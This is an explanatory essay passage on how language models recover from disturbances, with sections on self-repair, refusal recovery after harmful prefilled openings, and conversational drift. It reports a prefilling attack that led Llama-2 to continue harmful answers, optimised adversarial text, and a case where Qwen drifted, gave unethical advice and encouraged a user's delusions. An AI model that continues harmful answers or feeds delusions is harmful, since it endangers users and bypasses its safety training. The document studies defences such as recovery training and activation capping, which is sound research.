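Partial compensation of this kind does not require an attractor. Suppose a late layer always subtracts 70 percent of whatever an earlier layer contributes. If the earlier layer adds 10 to the logit, the late layer subtracts 7, leaving 3. Disabling the earlier layer removes both the 10 and the subtraction of 7, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10. By the measure above, the network has restored 70 percent of the loss, although the late layer followed the same rule both times.

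*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirms another simple source of compensation, LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If two contributions at right angles have lengths 3 and 4, their sum has length 5, and scaling it to length 1 reduces the longer contribution to 0.8. Without the shorter contribution, the longer one scales to 1, which is a quarter more. The study also found self-repair so noisy that it is extremely hard to summarise in one number, so the 70 percent from Chinchilla may not apply to other models or components.

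The component is also still missing when the model computes the next token, so the later layers have to compensate again and the compensation does not build up over time. Near an attractor, repeated updates would instead keep reducing the remaining 30 percent.

It is unclear why models compensate for disabled components. Some networks are trained with dropout, which disables random units and so makes the network learn to work without them, but this model was not. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by itself, which would favor networks that can work without them.

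### Resuming a refusal after a bad opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, disturbed the text itself by starting a model's answers to 330 harmful requests with the first few tokens of harmful answers written in advance. The model then continued each answer, and GPT-4 judged whether the continuation was harmful.

Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer when it wrote the opening itself, but when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42 percent of the time. Qi and colleagues attribute this to alignment training that mainly changes the first few tokens. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product close to zero by making only the first token unlikely, without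 making the rest any less likely once someone has supplied that token.

Ordinary training gives a model little practice at recovering once it has started a harmful answer. Example answers written by people do not start with harmful instructions and then refuse, and a model that has learned to refuse rarely starts an answer that way itself. The cellular automata had the same problem with kinds of damage that they never caused during training.

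The opening of an answer can also make a model less likely to comply with a harmful request. The pre-trained Llama-2-7B, which has had no alignment training, gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the requests. When its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2 percent. Continuing a refusal once it has begun is therefore weak evidence of alignment, since pre-training alone is enough to produce this behavior.

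To teach recovery, Qi and colleagues trained the chat model further on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Training minimised

α · E[−log p(r | x, h≤k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log p(y′ | x′)],

where x is a harmful request, h≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer, r is the refusal, and E denotes an average over examples. The first term is small when the model is likely to refuse after the bad opening. In the second term, x′ is an ordinary request and y′ is the original model's answer to it, which keeps the model useful. They set α to 0.2. In half the cases k was 0, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100.

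| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful continuations before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model lost little of its general usefulness. Its answers to ordinary requests beat those of an older model 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.8 percent before.

These results come close to an estimate of basin stability. If the region Q is the set of five-token openings, the share of runs that end acceptably rose from 0.58 to 0.97. But each run covers only one answer, so the results do not show whether the model would keep refusing later in the conversation. The openings came from a single source, a version of GPT-3.5 without its safeguards, and the test used at most 40 tokens, although training used up to 100.

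The training helped less against an adversary. Requests with added text found by an optimiser led to harmful answers 18.4 percent of the time after the training, down from 36.5 percent before it. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety.

Recovery is possible partly because the harmful request remains in the text, just as the maze solvers could recover when they received the puzzle at every step. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that the further a harmful answer had progressed, the more clearly the model's activations identified it as harmful. This signal was much clearer at tokens the researchers inserted, which normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, than at the tokens of the answer itself. A model may therefore contain the information it needs to stop but not use it unless an operator intervenes.

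*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a newer training method, Staged-Competence, whose effect extends further into the answer. In total, it suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Suppression measures how strongly a model resists a given harmful answer, which is related to a recovery rate but not the same.

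### Drift over many turns

A model's behaviour can also change gradually over a long conversation, which researchers call drift. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots keep following instructions given at the start. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a stronger model at each turn. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study with researchers from the AI company Anthropic, tracked drift in models' activations.

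| Study | Measure of drift | Main models | Length of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Score from 0 to 1 for following the initial instructions | LLaMA2-chat-70B, GPT-3.5 | 8 rounds |
| Dongre and colleagues | Divergence of next-token probabilities from GPT-4.1's | LLaMA-3.1-8B and 70B, Qwen2-7B | 8 turns in the rewriting task |
| Lu and colleagues | Position of the activations on a line between the usual assistant and other characters | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Up to 15 turns |

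Li and colleagues let two copies of a model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. One prompt required every reply to be in French. At each round they asked one copy a test question, without adding it to the conversation, and a program scored the answer. On average across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instructions less and less over the eight rounds. It also gradually adopted the other copy's instructions.

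They suspect that the model gives the system prompt too little weight as the conversation grows. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This suggests that the other speaker's text, more than the model's own, weakens the prompt's influence.

Their remedy replaces the share π with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and reduces the attention on everything else to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. Both this and repeating the system prompt before user messages slowed the drift, but stronger versions of either remedy lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. Both remedies act throughout the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model recovers once it has drifted.

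### Does drift settle at an equilibrium?

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift does not keep growing. In one task, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules, such as a formal tone, while the user made requests that increasingly conflicted with the rules. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a set goal. The models' divergence from GPT-4.1 fluctuated but did not grow without limit.

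They model the divergence D with a restoring force that pulls it towards an equilibrium. To look for this force, they fit the line ΔD = a + bD to the changes in D between turns. The change is zero at D = −a/b, which they take as the equilibrium. Each turn multiplies a deviation from it by 1 + b, so by the eigenvalue test the equilibrium is stable only if b lies between −2 and 0.

| Model | Goal reminders | b | Factor per turn, 1 + b | Estimated equilibrium |
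|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Noise alone would produce the negative slopes that Dongre and colleagues read as evidence of a restoring force. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around 15, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be about −1, as it is in the two fits for the 70B model. In the last row, the factor of −1.44 means deviations would switch sign and grow by 44 percent per turn, so the estimated equilibrium would be unstable. The fits are also uncertain, because each eight-turn conversation provides only seven changes.

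Reminding the models of their goal had a modest effect. In the shop and airline tasks, two reminders lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent. Scores from a language model judge, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. In the rewriting task, however, the estimated equilibrium of the 70B model rose slightly. In one published example, the 8B model exceeded the word limit for two turns and complied again after a reminder, so the example doesn't show recovery without intervention.

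A model can also settle at an equilibrium that is worse than its starting point. Suppose a model's score for following instructions starts at 1 and each turn changes it from s to 0.5s + 0.3. The score falls to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 and approaches 0.6, an attractor at which the model only partly follows instructions. The decline that Li and colleagues observed could therefore be the start of the levelling-off that Dongre and colleagues describe. The model has recovered only if its score returns to its original level.

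### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured drift in models' activations. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged its activations for each one. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of these characters to the model's usual assistant character. Projecting the activations onto this axis gives a number that is high when the model behaves as its usual assistant character.

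Language models played the users in the main experiment, with 100 conversations for each subject. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. Models further from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with a moderate correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52.

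The content of the latest user message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variance in the model's position, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. The 10 percent figure is weak support for this, because if a user stays on one subject, the position changes little from turn to turn, and noise can account for much of the change. A stronger test would predict the position from the latest message and the previous position together.

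One conversation did show a return. In the first message, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its position on the axis fell. It then gave unethical advice. As the user asked for ordinary explanations, its position rose back into the assistant's range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. Lu and colleagues say this demonstrates an "Assistant attractor".

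No operator intervened, but the user's questions helped bring the model back. In another conversation, a user kept insisting that Qwen was conscious, and the model stayed far from the assistant end and encouraged the user's delusions. The model's own dynamics evidently could not overcome that user's messages.

Lu and colleagues also tested an intervention called activation capping, which changes the activations h to

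h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, a position of 3 becomes 5, while a position of 7 stays the same. Applied to several layers at every token, this cut harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a dangerous character by nearly 60 percent, without lowering its overall performance on four tests of ability. When they replayed the harmful conversations with capping, Qwen no longer reinforced the user's delusions.

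The cap prevents drift in one direction while it is switched on, but it does not enlarge a basin in the original model. Changes in other directions can still matter. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon are about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

### Whether "attractor" is meant literally

Even when a conversation returns to its usual tone, it does not return to an earlier state, because the text has grown. Any attractor must therefore be a set of texts that share some property, such as following the system prompt. If a program drops the oldest text when the conversation reaches a length limit, it eventually removes a disturbance, but it may also remove the system prompt.

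Random sampling means that a conversation can leave such a set at any time. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance per turn of drifting away from its assistant character and, once away, a 20 percent chance per turn of returning. In the long run it spends about 95 percent of its turns as the assistant, but the chance that it never leaves during a given 100-turn conversation is only 37 percent.

If a program always chose the most likely token, kept only a fixed number of recent tokens, and received no new input, its text would eventually enter a repeating cycle, because only a finite number of texts can fit within that limit. The cycle, which might be a single repeated phrase, would be an attractor in the strict sense. Ordinary conversations don't reliably meet any of these conditions.

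User messages act as an external input, like the cues that steer reservoir networks, so a test used on those networks could be adapted to conversations. A researcher would disturb one of two identical copies of a conversation, then send the same later messages to both. If the difference in their behaviour shrank, the effect of the disturbance would be fading. Because the model's replies are sampled randomly, the test would need many repetitions, and comparing pairs of undisturbed copies would show how much difference to expect from chance.

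None of the studies in this section estimates the basin stability of an assistant in use. Such an estimate would require a set of disturbances, a definition of acceptable behaviour, a time limit for returning to it, and a rule for what users say next. The estimate would apply only to the kind of user the rule describes, since the same Qwen model recovered with a user who asked for explanations but kept drifting with one who insisted that it was conscious.
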